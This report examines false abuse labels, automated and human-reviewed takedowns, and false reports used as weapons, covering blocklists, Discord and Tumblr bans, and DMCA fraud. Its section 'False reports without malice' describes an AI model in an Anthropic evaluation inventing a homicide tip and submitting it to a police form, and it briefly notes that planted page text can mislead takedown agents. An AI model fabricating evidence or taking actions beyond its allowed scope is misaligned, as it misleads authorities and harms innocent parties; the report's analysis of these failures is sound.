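The argument about other causes is harder to assess. One vendor's reply to Robertson ties at least one block to Koi's report. Other vendors may have been using Proofpoint's label, or copies of it that remained after the original was gone. Blocklist entries often have no recorded source, so both sides may be unable to show which label caused which block. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the motions to dismiss.

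### A "wallet drainer" on a government login page

*Reputational Denial of Service*, by TCG, a contractor that supports US federal agencies, describes a simpler false label. PhishDestroy sent the security chief of one of TCG's clients an abuse report that labeled the client's site a "Cryptocurrency Wallet Drainer", a tool that empties victims' cryptocurrency accounts. TCG says PhishDestroy demanded the domain's immediate suspension and linked to a scan on urlscan.io, a service that loads a web page and records what it finds.

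TCG's staff confirmed that urlscan.io was trustworthy and assumed that the report was therefore valid. They then checked whether somebody was forging the client's emails or had slipped malicious code into its software, and found no sign of either. They opened the scan only after these checks, and it showed an ordinary government login page.

TCG appealed, and PhishDestroy's system automatically approved the appeal within 90 minutes, without an explanation. Until then, the label could reach people well beyond PhishDestroy's users. TCG says the security tools Wallet Guard and Honeybadger use PhishDestroy's blocklist directly, and that people can add it to the filtering programs Pi-hole and AdGuard.

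PhishDestroy does not appear to have published its side of this incident, but its general descriptions of its process conflict with TCG's account. PhishDestroy says that a person reviews every takedown request before it goes out, and its *Domain owner appeal* says that the reports ask registrars to investigate and never demand blocking. TCG doesn't name the agency or give a date, so outsiders cannot check which version is right, and PhishDestroy may have changed its procedures since. If a person did review this report, they approved it even though the attached scan showed nothing wrong.

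An unchecked label can get onto the list because PhishDestroy lets contributors with a good record submit domains without checks. PhishDestroy acknowledges that some have abused this.

PhishDestroy also claims a false positive rate below 0.01%. If that means the share of its 223,000 tracked domains that are legitimate, it amounts to at most about 22 mistakes. The project does not explain how it calculated the figure. If the figure is based on successful appeals, it leaves out legitimate domains whose owners never noticed the listing.

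PhishDestroy makes appeals unusually easy. They are free and need no proof of ownership, and the system removes a listing if no reviewer confirms it within 48 hours. The project also publishes its corrections and now offers an apology letter that owners can forward to their registrar.

The fastest way off the list is for domains that have no current detections and appear on Tranco, a ranking of popular websites. PhishDestroy says it removes these automatically within minutes, which may be how the government site got off the list so quickly. This would not help the potter, whose shop is unlikely to be in the ranking. If other companies have already copied the false label, their copies can count as detections, so the owners who most need quick removal may not qualify for it.

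### When Google flags a whole domain

Most browsers use Google Safe Browsing, so few labels reach as many people as one of its warnings. On 25 September 2025, Google flagged all of statichost.eu, a web hosting service, for about six hours. Each customer had an address ending in statichost.eu. Visitors to these sites saw a full-page warning or could not get in, and some customers who used their own domains were also affected.

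The label had a real basis, as Eric Selin, the company's founder, writes that several phishing sites had appeared on customer addresses over a weekend. The error was in the label's scope, as it would be if a list flagged all of stallhouse.example over one shop's page. In *Google Safe Browsing incident*, Selin (2025) says he does not think Google did anything particularly wrong by flagging malicious content, although it cast "a pretty wide net".

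Google gave Selin a list of the phishing sites, and he deleted the sites. He could not reach a person at Google, but he requested a review through Search Console, Google's site for website owners. The warning disappeared within a few hours.

Selin has since moved customers' sites to a separate domain, statichost.page, and applied to add it to the Public Suffix List. The list contains domains whose subdomains belong to different people, so software that uses it can treat each customer as a separate site. Stallhouse couldn't do the same without changing its shops' addresses, because they are all on one domain and differ only after the slash.

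### When a registry trusts the flag

A Safe Browsing warning leaves the site running, and visitors can sometimes click through the warning, but a registry that acts on it can take the whole domain offline.

This happened to ssiddharth, the owner of a .online domain, in 2026. *The Risks of Using .online Domains* describes how Google flagged the site soon after ssiddharth bought the domain through the registrar Namecheap. Radix, the registry for .online, then suspended the domain, citing the Google listing, and told ssiddharth to get the domain delisted before contacting Radix.

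In *Registries blocking domains on Googles Safe Browsing blacklist*, ryan87, a user of the domain trading forum NamePros, explains that owners have to verify their domain in Search Console before they can see what Google objected to or ask for a review. Verification depends on the domain name system, and the hold had removed the domain from that system, so the owner could not complete the step that Radix required before lifting the hold.

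Google had flagged the post author's 25-year-old family domain because of what the author calls a false positive on a single subdomain. An owner whose domain still works can at least ask for a review.

The message in this case referred the owner to Google, but the owner may also have been able to ask Radix for help. Openprovider's *Abuse investigation by registries* explains that owners of suspended Radix domains can send Radix a request with their reasons. Radix could also lift a hold briefly so that the owner can verify the domain.

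Like Radix, many registries use public blocklists in their own investigations, according to the registrar Openprovider, which says that some suspend domains without telling it. An older post on Domain Name Wire says the .xyz registry automatically suspends domains that appear on blocklists. The writer learned that one of his own domains was down only when he happened to log into his Namecheap account.

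### Why labels are quick to add and slow to remove

PhishDestroy can send a new label to more than 50 vendors at once. An owner who wants a false label removed everywhere must contact each one, because there is no central list to correct. VirusTotal tells owners that it cannot change the verdicts it displays and refers owners to the individual vendors. It also stores some results, so a detection may still appear after the vendor has withdrawn it.

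A false label can persist even when most vendors remove it. If an owner writes to 50 vendors and each independently has a 90% chance of removing the label, about five will still be blocking. The chance that all 50 remove it is about 0.5%. Robertson told Axios that there are "hundreds of lists" and that it is unclear which internet providers and businesses use which security company.

Browsers can also warn visitors about a site that isn't on the best-known list. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari (2026)*, two website owners report that Safari warned visitors away from their sites even though the sites weren't on Google's list. One of them found that Safari stores separate lists from Google and Apple. When that owner moved to a new domain and redirected visitors from the old one, the warning appeared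 on the new domain almost immediately. These warnings may not have been mistakes, though. Both owners later realised that their hosting company was under US sanctions for serving criminals, so Apple may have had good reason to distrust its addresses.

How quickly a correction spreads depends partly on whether each copy of the label stays linked to its source. A home filter that subscribes to PhishDestroy's list will automatically lose a deleted entry at its next update. But if a vendor copied Koi's indicators into its own database in January, Koi's edit to a web page in February would not have changed that database. Koi could have told vendors about the correction, as MeetingTV asked, but the way these lists work did not require it to.

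Vendors also have little reason to unblock a domain quickly. If the domain turns out to be malicious, the vendor's customers may get hacked and will blame the vendor. Keeping a harmless domain blocked means customers lose access to a webinar service that most of them have never heard of. The webinar service isn't paying the vendor, and US law gives makers of blocking software immunity from some lawsuits.

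## Human review and how it fails

Operators often respond to concerns about automated takedowns by saying that a person reviews them. PhishDestroy promises this for every takedown request it sends, and BrandShield's chief executive gave a similar assurance after the itch.io outage. How much this review protects a wrongly targeted owner depends on when the reviewer looks, what they can see, and whether their decision affects the outcome.

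### Before, after or by sample

When a person has to approve each removal in advance, any mistake they catch does no harm. A reviewer at Stallhouse who recognises the potter's delivery form as genuine can reject the agent's request, and the potter loses no sales. If the screen shows what else is on the domain, the reviewer can also see that a hold would take four thousand shops offline. But approval takes time, and the median phishing page lasts less than six hours. Approval also can't catch an error made later, when a person or a program carries out the decision.

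Reviewing removals afterwards limits how long a mistake lasts. If staff check every case within an hour, a business taken down by mistake loses at most an hour's trade. Reviewing only the cases where owners complain misses mistakes that go unreported. Some complaints may also never reach a person. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban by Meta's AI is often through more AI.

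Staff can also check a random sample of removals. Checking one in a hundred will miss about 99% of the mistakes, so sampling does little for individual owners. But it can reveal a mistake the agent keeps making, such as misjudging delivery forms, and the operator can then fix the cause.

### How Discord kept banning people its staff had cleared

In July 2026 the chat platform Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes the company's explanation. Discord's software compares uploads with known harmful material and flags anything similar. It is supposed to pause the account's uploads while a member of the Trust and Safety team reviews the flagged content. Because of a bug, it banned the account instead. The same bug stopped the software from lifting bans automatically, so accounts stayed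 banned even after staff had cleared them.

Discord counted around 8,200 wrongly banned accounts from May until the week before its statement, and another 200 over the weekend just before it. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, said grid-like images accounted for only the 200 weekend bans, and the rest involved other harmless images. Much of the coverage was about grids because people had lost their accounts over chessboards and Minecraft inventories. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that one user claimed Discord had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material and permanently suspended the account.

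Reports disagree about whether staff reviewed the images. LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* both describe a glitch that bypassed human review. Discord says staff did review the images and reached the right decision, but the users were banned before the review and stayed banned after it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) follows Discord's account. If Discord is right, hiring more reviewers would not have helped, because the software did not act on their decisions.

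This account relies on Discord's own statements. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that a community note on Discord's post disputes the claim that everyone affected is now unbanned. Discord's statement is also inconsistent, because Discord said that a member of staff "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken", but the software was meant to pause uploads before anyone had looked at them. A pause is much milder than a ban, but it still affects the user before a person has reviewed the case.

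Discord took about two months to notice the problem. If the 8,200 bans were spread evenly from the start of May, there were about 250 every two days, so the weekend that got Discord's attention was not unusual. Discord probably noticed then because users had spotted a pattern they could describe. According to Windows Central, the controversy began when one user posted that any square grid could trigger a ban.

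Discord could have found the bug much earlier by counting the accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned, since there should have been none. Checking a 1% sample of all bans against the reviewers' verdicts would also have exposed it, turning up about nine wrongful bans in an average week. The reviewers presumably saw the image but not what had happened to the account, so they had no reason to report a problem.

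Many users blamed AI for the bans. Dellinger notes that Discord seemed to avoid the word in its explanation, although the company has written elsewhere about using machine learning against child abuse material. The matching software made the false flags, but an ordinary software bug turned them into lasting bans.

### Tumblr's bans in March 2026

In March 2026, an automated system at the blogging platform Tumblr banned dozens of accounts in one afternoon. Bonifield (2026), in *An automated moderation error left Tumblr users panicked*, reports that fewer than 200 accounts were banned, many of them by mistake. Tumblr's owner, Automattic, restored the wrongly flagged users and switched the system off while working to improve it.

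Tumblr's email to some banned users attributed the ban to an "internally-generated report" and added that "automated means may have been used". From this, users can't tell whether anybody looked at their accounts. Automattic has not said whether a person was supposed to approve the bans. At five minutes each, approving 200 bans would have taken one person about 17 hours.

Numerous users told the Verge that the bans seemed to fall disproportionately on trans women. Automattic's head of communications, Chenda Ngak, acknowledged that the wrongly flagged users included trans people but said there was "no evidence" that they were overrepresented. Neither claim is well supported, because people who contact a journalist are not a random sample of those affected, and Automattic published no breakdown and may not know which of its users are trans. Users had some reason for suspicion. In 2022 Tumblr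 settled with New York City's human rights commission over a 2018 adult content ban, imposed under a previous owner, that had reportedly affected LGBTQ+ content disproportionately. The settlement required a review of Tumblr's moderation algorithms.

### Whether reviewers overrule the software

Discord's reviewers apparently judged the images correctly, but experiments suggest that reviewers often judge incorrectly when a machine has already given them an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. TCG's staff did something similar when they believed a false report because it linked to a scanner they trusted.

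Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 online workers on a task that resembles checking an agent's findings. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved a mistyped number and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. Many false positives in takedowns are probably of this harder kind. The potter's form does show a postal logo and ask for card details, and a reviewer can clear it only by knowing when a shop may do both.

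Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's figure. This group rejected fewer figures than the others and let more errors through. Their overall accuracy was no worse, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. An operator whose reviewers can approve a takedown with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it should expect more approvals. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

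Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their results don't show how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) included people working alone. On 122 items where the model had low confidence, participants who saw its two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On the items the model got wrong, they did no better than people without help, though some of these items may have been hard for everyone.

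In the earlier example of a queue of 2,000 reported pages, suppose that reviewers approved 77% of the agent's correct flags and 61% of its wrong ones.

| | Phishing pages removed | Legitimate pages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 984 | 100 | 91% |
| Agent with reviewers | 758 | 61 | 93% |

The reviewers would save 39 legitimate pages from takedown and leave 226 more phishing pages online. Their approval would multiply the odds that a page is phishing by only about 1.3, compared with 9.84 for the agent's flag. Reviewers should do better on obvious cases, but Doppel, for example, sends its analysts the unclear ones.

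### Alert fatigue

Security analysts have a related problem called alert fatigue, in which repeated false alarms make them pay less attention to the next alert. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) survey more than a decade of attempts to screen alerts with AI. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) list false alarms and attackers who move faster than manual triage among the reasons defenders want autonomous agents.

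The evidence on how much fatigue worsens decisions is weaker. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic with "99% false positives" in its title, but that study was qualitative and covered analysts' perspectives, so the number is not a general error rate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) also treats fatigue as harmful to decisions, but its results come from simulations, and it leaves a planned experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners to future work.

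Takedown reviewers face the reverse of the analysts' situation. If 99% of alerts are false, an analyst can dismiss every alert without looking and be right 99% of the time, but will miss every real attack. A reviewer who approves every takedown request without looking is equally accurate if 99% of the agent's requests are correct, but will remove honest sites whenever the agent is wrong.

### How long a reviewer has for each case

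Takedown operators don't appear to publish their reviewers' caseloads, so any estimate needs assumptions. There were about 416,000 phishing actions on Cloudflare's hosting services in the second half of 2025, or roughly 15,800 a week. If a person had to approve each one, ten reviewers who each spent six hours a day on cases, five days a week, would have 68 seconds per case.

| Time per case | Reviewers needed | What there might be time for |
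|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 3 | A glance at the screenshot |
| 1 minute | 9 | Reading the page and the agent's reasons |
| 5 minutes | 44 | Looking up the business and the other sites on the domain |
| 30 minutes | 264 | Tracing where the form sends its data |

Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds per table checking one number for the first three tables, and 48 seconds per table for the rest. Kaur and colleagues' agent typically finished an investigation in about 44 seconds. A person with 68 seconds can't repeat that investigation, so they mostly have to judge the agent's summary of it.

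These are averages, but phishing arrives in waves. If a third of a week's cases came in on one day, the same ten-person team would have about 41 seconds for each. Reviewers could save time by approving takedowns of near-identical pages as a group, but then one careless approval could take down every page in the group.

The table also suggests that some operators could do much more review than they do. Forty-four reviewers would be far too many for a small volunteer project, but not for a large network company. For copyright, by contrast, spending five minutes on each of the 108 million removal requests in Urban and colleagues' six-month archive would have taken about 11,400 reviewers.

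An operator can also send only some cases to human reviewers. If ten reviewers handled a tenth of Cloudflare's actions, they would have more than 11 minutes for each. Choosing that tenth is difficult, because a model that is wrong about the potter's form with high confidence will not flag it for review.

### When review does reduce errors

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that matched their real job, so experienced abuse analysts may do better than Beck and colleagues' participants. But an analyst with 68 seconds per case and a daily target has much the same reason to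 hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

The closest parallel to takedown review is the review of default judgments, which are court rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. The reviewer has only the other side's papers, much as a takedown reviewer usually has only the reporter's evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked such cases against a list of requirements. The AI assistant alone did better than unassisted people on every requirement, and people working with the assistant did better still on most of them. These people caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice hurt.

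What reviewers are shown also affects their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with help from an AI assistant. On claims where the assistant had low confidence, some ways of presenting its work raised accuracy when it was right but lowered it when it was wrong, with no overall gain. Showing only the evidence it had found, along with its search results, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its judgment was right and did not measurably lower accuracy when it was wrong. Similarly, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same over-reliance.

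A takedown reviewer could see the page, the domain's history and the rest of the shop before seeing the agent's verdict of "malicious", and could answer narrower questions, such as whether the card details go to the shop's usual payment company. This would help less if the agent had collected only incriminating evidence, because a file with a postal logo and a card form but without the shop's catalogue would mislead even a careful reviewer.

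Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several conditions for real oversight: reviewers know they may override the system, have the information they need when they decide, and face no career penalty for slowing the queue. It also recommends training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong.

Such cases could test reviewers as well as train them. At 68 seconds each, a reviewer gets through about 316 cases a day, and if the agent is right 99% of the time, only about three of those are legitimate pages. A reviewer who mistakenly approves all three takedowns will look no different from a careful one. If the operator secretly adds 20 legitimate pages to the queue over a month and the reviewer approves takedowns for 12 of them, the operator has a rough measure of how many mistakes the review misses, without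 taking any legitimate site offline.

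## False reports used as a weapon

A removal system that trusts its reporters also gives power to dishonest ones. Somebody who wants a rival's shop or a critical article to disappear can get an intermediary to remove it by falsely reporting it as harmful, without breaking into anything.

### When a false report pays

Let c be the cost of filing a false report, q the chance that it leads to a removal, g the attacker's gain for each day the target is offline, and t the number of days until the target is back. If the attacker also has a probability r of paying a penalty F, a false report pays when

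q × g × t > c + r × F

Dismissing the complaint ends the outage, but the attacker keeps whatever they gained during it. The inequality doesn't include the target's loss, so an attack that does enormous damage for a small gain can still be worthwhile to the attacker.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival pottery earns €40 more each day the potter's shop is offline, and that the potter needs three days to get it back online. A successful report is then worth €120 to the rival. If nobody punishes false reporters, the rival's average profit depends on how the host treats reports and how much each one costs to send.

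| How the host handles a report | Chance of removal | Profit per report at €20 each | Profit per report at €0.10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews it | 5% | −€14 | €5.90 |
| Software acts on it without checking | 60% | €52 | €71.90 |
| Software examines the page first | 1% | −€18.80 | €1.10 |

Automatic action can therefore make false reports much more profitable or much less so, depending on whether the software checks the reported page or acts on the report alone.

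Attackers can also automate their reports, which lowers c, the cost per report. At ten cents a report, the rival makes money even against the careful software, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €2,000 penalty would make the attack unprofitable.

Reports take little effort to file, so an attacker can also try repeatedly. If each report has a 1% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, 100 reports have about a 63% chance of causing at least one removal. Repeating a complaint might work on a group of hurried reviewers, but it would not help against software that always gives the same answer to the same complaint.

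### Copyright notices against rival T-shirt shops

The best-documented attacks use copyright notices. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, a service such as Google risks losing its protection from copyright claims if it receives a valid notice and doesn't act quickly. The sender must identify the work and the allegedly infringing material, but doesn't have to prove that they own the copyright.

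In November 2023 Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien. Google's *Complaint* (2023) accuses them of using at least 65 Google accounts to send fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, particularly those of online shops selling T-shirts. The men appeared to be connected to T-shirt shops themselves. Google suspected that their notices against more than half a million other addresses were also false.

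Many of the notices were crude. The senders claimed to represent Amazon, Taylor Swift and Elon Musk, and once used Musk's name to complain about a shirt that read "Pharmacy Technician". They sometimes typed "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" in the company name field. Google says it uses both staff and software to review notices, yet it removed a significant number of the targeted pages from its search results before anyone worked out what was happening.

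One retailer lost far more than the others. Between August and December 2022, the notices targeted over 35,000 of its web addresses, and its traffic fell during the Christmas season. Google estimates that the retailer and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue. Google also lost $2–3 million, because the retailer was a major advertiser.

These are Google's allegations, and no trial tested them because the defendants never appeared. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment in September and permanently banned the two men from sending Google false notices or creating Google accounts. Google didn't ask for money in its request for the judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. The men therefore faced no financial penalty for a scheme that allegedly cost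 one retailer and its sellers $5 million, and a California court may find the ban hard to enforce in Vietnam.

### Notices that hide news articles

Other senders use the same law to hide journalism. Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, the public archive of removal requests, found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to misuse the DMCA. They came from only 30 senders and targeted 550 domains, mostly news sites. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that the targeted articles generally concerned allegations such as corruption and sexual harassment against the same set of people.

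The senders copied a genuine article, published the copy with a false earlier date, and claimed that the genuine article was the copy. Such a claim is much harder to check than a phishing report. A scanner can detect that a page asks for card details, but it can't determine from the text alone which of two identical articles came first. A reader commenting on Techdirt's article suggested looking up both addresses in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. If the archive had a copy of the genuine article from before the supposed original first appeared, that would be good evidence of fraud, but the archive doesn't hold every page.

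Some campaigns are easier to spot when reviewers compare many notices. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes a search of Lumen that found 180 notices with identical text, each from a company that did not exist. Public archives such as Lumen let outsiders find these patterns, which sometimes leads to corrections. Google restored 52,000 links after the Wall Street Journal shared its findings with the company, according to Harvard Law School's *Shine On*.

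Software probably sends some of the notices. Berkman Klein Center's *More Local News Caught in Flood of Unrelated Copyright Takedown Requests* (2024) quotes Lumen's view that the scale of one campaign, and the appearance of local news articles in unrelated requests, "point toward an automated system". Lumen adds that the exact mechanism is unclear. The sender may have harmed the local papers through carelessness rather than by targeting them.

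A false notice can succeed even when its claim is easy to disprove. In June 2026, somebody using the name DRF Corporation sent Google a copyright notice against an article in the trade publication Press Gazette that criticised Clickout Media, a casino marketing company. The notice claimed that the article copied a Reddit post, but comparing the two pages would have shown that they covered different subjects. Google removed the article from its search results and restored it a few days later. Waugh (2026) writes in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that Google never notified Press Gazette, which found out from search specialists following the story. DRF Corporation had filed more than 10,000 requests, and Waugh does not establish who was behind them.

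Waugh also cites research suggesting that 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million DMCA requests a day. If they read every request, each reviewer would have less than three seconds per request in an eight-hour day, so software must handle most of them.

Google responds that the vast majority of its DMCA removals come from reporters with a record of valid requests. The number of false notices can still be large. If 1% of a million daily requests were false, that would be 10,000 a day.

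False notices can also lead to the removal of more than the articles they target. Masson, a law student at Osgoode Hall, describes how fraudulent copyright complaints about particular articles accumulated and led to the removal of a cryptocurrency critic's entire blog.

### Reports for hire

People who don't want to send false reports themselves may be able to buy them. Waugh found dozens of profiles on freelance marketplaces such as Fiverr offering DMCA takedowns, some for as little as €20 per request. One promised to "mass report" and remove "defamatory harmful links". The DMCA covers copyright, not defamation, so that seller was at least willing to use the wrong kind of complaint. Other sellers may be helping artists and photographers with genuine claims.

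On social media, mass reporting means getting many accounts to complain about the same person or post. If one customer paid for a hundred complaints, together they are no stronger evidence than a single complaint, like blocklist entries copied from the same source. Critics of Clickout Media told Waugh that they had suffered account bans and hacking, and LinkedIn removed one critic's repost of a Press Gazette article. Neither this evidence nor the adverts prove that paid reports caused a particular ban or removal, and LinkedIn may have removed the repost for another reason.

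BforeAI's *Abuse-Management-as-a-Service* describes an advert posted on a cybercrime forum on 13 April 2026 by a seller who claimed to process more than 15,000 abuse reports a day. Prices ranged from about $100 for mass phishing reports to $1,000 for a fast domain hold at certain registrars. The seller also offered to get holds lifted, so they could in principle charge one customer to take a shop offline and then charge the shop's owner to bring it back.

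BforeAI, a security vendor with an interest in new threats, says the seller's claims would be difficult to confirm. The volume seems high. Cloudflare received about 1,400 reports a day of phishing on its hosting services in the second half of 2025, so 15,000 would be more than ten times as many. The seller might be spreading the reports over many intermediaries, counting each address separately, or exaggerating.

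The prices matter more than the volume. If a $1,000 hold worked against stallhouse.example, the traders would lose nearly €400,000, based on the earlier invented figures. A competing shop platform would need to gain only a tiny fraction of that to cover the fee.

BforeAI also points out that false reports can delay the removal of real phishing. Reviewing 15,000 reports a day at one minute each would take 250 hours, or about 42 reviewers working six hours each. A phisher could profit from the delay even if the reviewers rejected every false report.

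### Forged traffic that made honest systems complain

In October 2024, an attacker got other people's software to file false complaints about Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteer-run servers called relays.

The attacker sent traffic that looked like a scan for vulnerable computers across the internet, and forged the sender addresses so that it seemed to come from Tor relays and other Tor servers. Some of the systems that received it automatically sent complaints to the relays' hosting companies, including OVH and Hetzner. The first complaints arrived on 20 October. Investigators found the real source and shut it down on 7 November.

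The damage was limited. The Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that a few relays went offline temporarily and that users noticed no effect. But some volunteers still had to persuade their hosts to reinstate their accounts after the attack ended. A reply in the mailing-list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (2024) predicted several more days of trouble while hosts worked through the mistaken complaints they had already received.

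The systems that complained had received traffic with those addresses on it, but they wrongly treated the address as proof of who had sent it. The sender can put any address on this kind of traffic, just as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. If a host received complaints from ten such systems, all ten could describe the traffic accurately and still be based on the same forgery.

### False reports without malice

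A false report can also come from an AI model that nobody told to lie. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

The model filled in the form, writing that it might have information and "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police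 a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The tip did little direct harm because the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases it found of this and related behaviour had "minimal real-world impact". The police did not learn about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later, and they called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they asked technology companies to prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

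Claude was not working as a takedown agent, and one tip does not show how often such agents invent evidence. But a takedown agent would be harder to catch. It sends reports as part of its job, fills in the contact details, and may have a good record with the recipient, so a spam filter would be less likely to block an invented claim. Text planted on a hostile page can also mislead an agent into reporting an innocent site.

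### Checking the reporter

Many proposed defences try to separate honest reporters from dishonest ones. BforeAI suggests that registrars score reporters by reputation, and Google has long had a separate programme for proven senders of copyright notices. This helps with established companies that send many reports. It does less against people like Nguyen and Pham, whose 65 accounts averaged about 1,800 addresses each, because an attacker with a bad record can open a new account.

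Giving every new account a low score would also affect genuine reporters. The American Bar Association's *Beyond DMCA* includes Google's observation that smaller senders tend to make proportionately more errors. A photographer reporting a stolen picture for the first time also has no record, and is more likely than a film studio to fill in the form incorrectly.

Reputation scores can also overstate the accuracy of dishonest senders when based on objections instead of random checks. If only 2% of wrongly targeted owners object, and the intermediary counts every uncontested removal as correct, a sender whose reports are all false will appear to be 98% accurate.

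Identity checks would make it harder to file notices under Elon Musk's name. Google's form accepts a typed name as a signature. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh that acting on a notice without checking the sender's ID or the validity of their claim was "bonkers". A verified name also makes penalties possible, because a target needs to know who filed a notice in order to sue them. But an identity check confirms only who is making the claim, so someone using their real name can still say they wrote an article they copied.

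Limits on the number of reports have to apply to people rather than accounts. If Google had allowed each account 100 addresses a day, 65 accounts could still have reported 117,000 addresses in 18 days. With the same limit on each verified person, the two men would have needed about 19 months to report that many. Large rights holders would need exemptions, because they may find thousands of pirated copies in a day.

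Intermediaries can also monitor how many notices each target receives. If notices suddenly arrive against 35,000 of one shop's pages, the volume alone is a good reason to check a few before removing the rest. BforeAI recommends watching for unusually high volumes against one domain and grouping similar complaints. This would help against a campaign, but not against a single convincing report that asks a registrar to put a domain on hold.

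The Tor attack would have got past most of these checks at first, because the reporters were real and believed what they reported. Checking reporters' reputations could have helped later, because much of the reporting came from one domain, and the Tor Project backed calls to treat that domain's reports with caution.

### Trusted flaggers

Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can recognise an organisation as a trusted flagger if it has expertise in a kind of illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and reports carefully and accurately. Online platforms must give its notices priority. The organisation must publish a yearly report on its notices, and the regulator can withdraw the status if too many are inaccurate.

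An outside regulator is harder to fool than an automatic score, and a T-shirt seller with 65 accounts would not qualify for trusted flagger status. But that status entitles a flagger only to a faster decision, and the platform still has to decide whether the content is illegal. Giving trusted flaggers priority can also slow down everyone else's reports. Individuals can't become trusted flaggers, so they have to find one that handles their kind of complaint or wait in the ordinary queue.

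### Penalties for false reporters

Section 512(f) of US copyright law lets both the person whose material was taken down and the service that removed it sue the sender of a false notice for damages, as Google did. The sender is liable only if they "knowingly materially" misrepresented that the material was infringing, and the "knowingly" requirement makes most cases hard to win.

The leading case is Lenz v. Universal. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube take down a 29-second home video in which Stephanie Lenz's toddler danced to a Prince song. Lenz sued, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But it also held that an honest belief that the use was not fair is enough, even if unreasonable. The parties settled in 2018.

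This rule gives senders little reason to look closely. A sender who opens the page and sees an obvious fair use can no longer honestly claim otherwise, but one who relies on software and never looks can say they did not know. A sender who deliberately avoided finding out could still be liable, but the target would have to prove it. In its first opinion, the court suggested that algorithms might be an acceptable way to consider fair use. It dropped that passage when it amended the opinion in 2016, leaving open how an automated sender can meet the duty to consider fair use.

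The DMCA also requires the sender to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, but not that the material infringes. Nguyen and Pham's notices were false about authorisation too. Courtney Radsch, who studies the misuse of copyright against journalists, told Waugh that, as far as she could tell, nobody had enforced this provision in any of the cases involving journalists.

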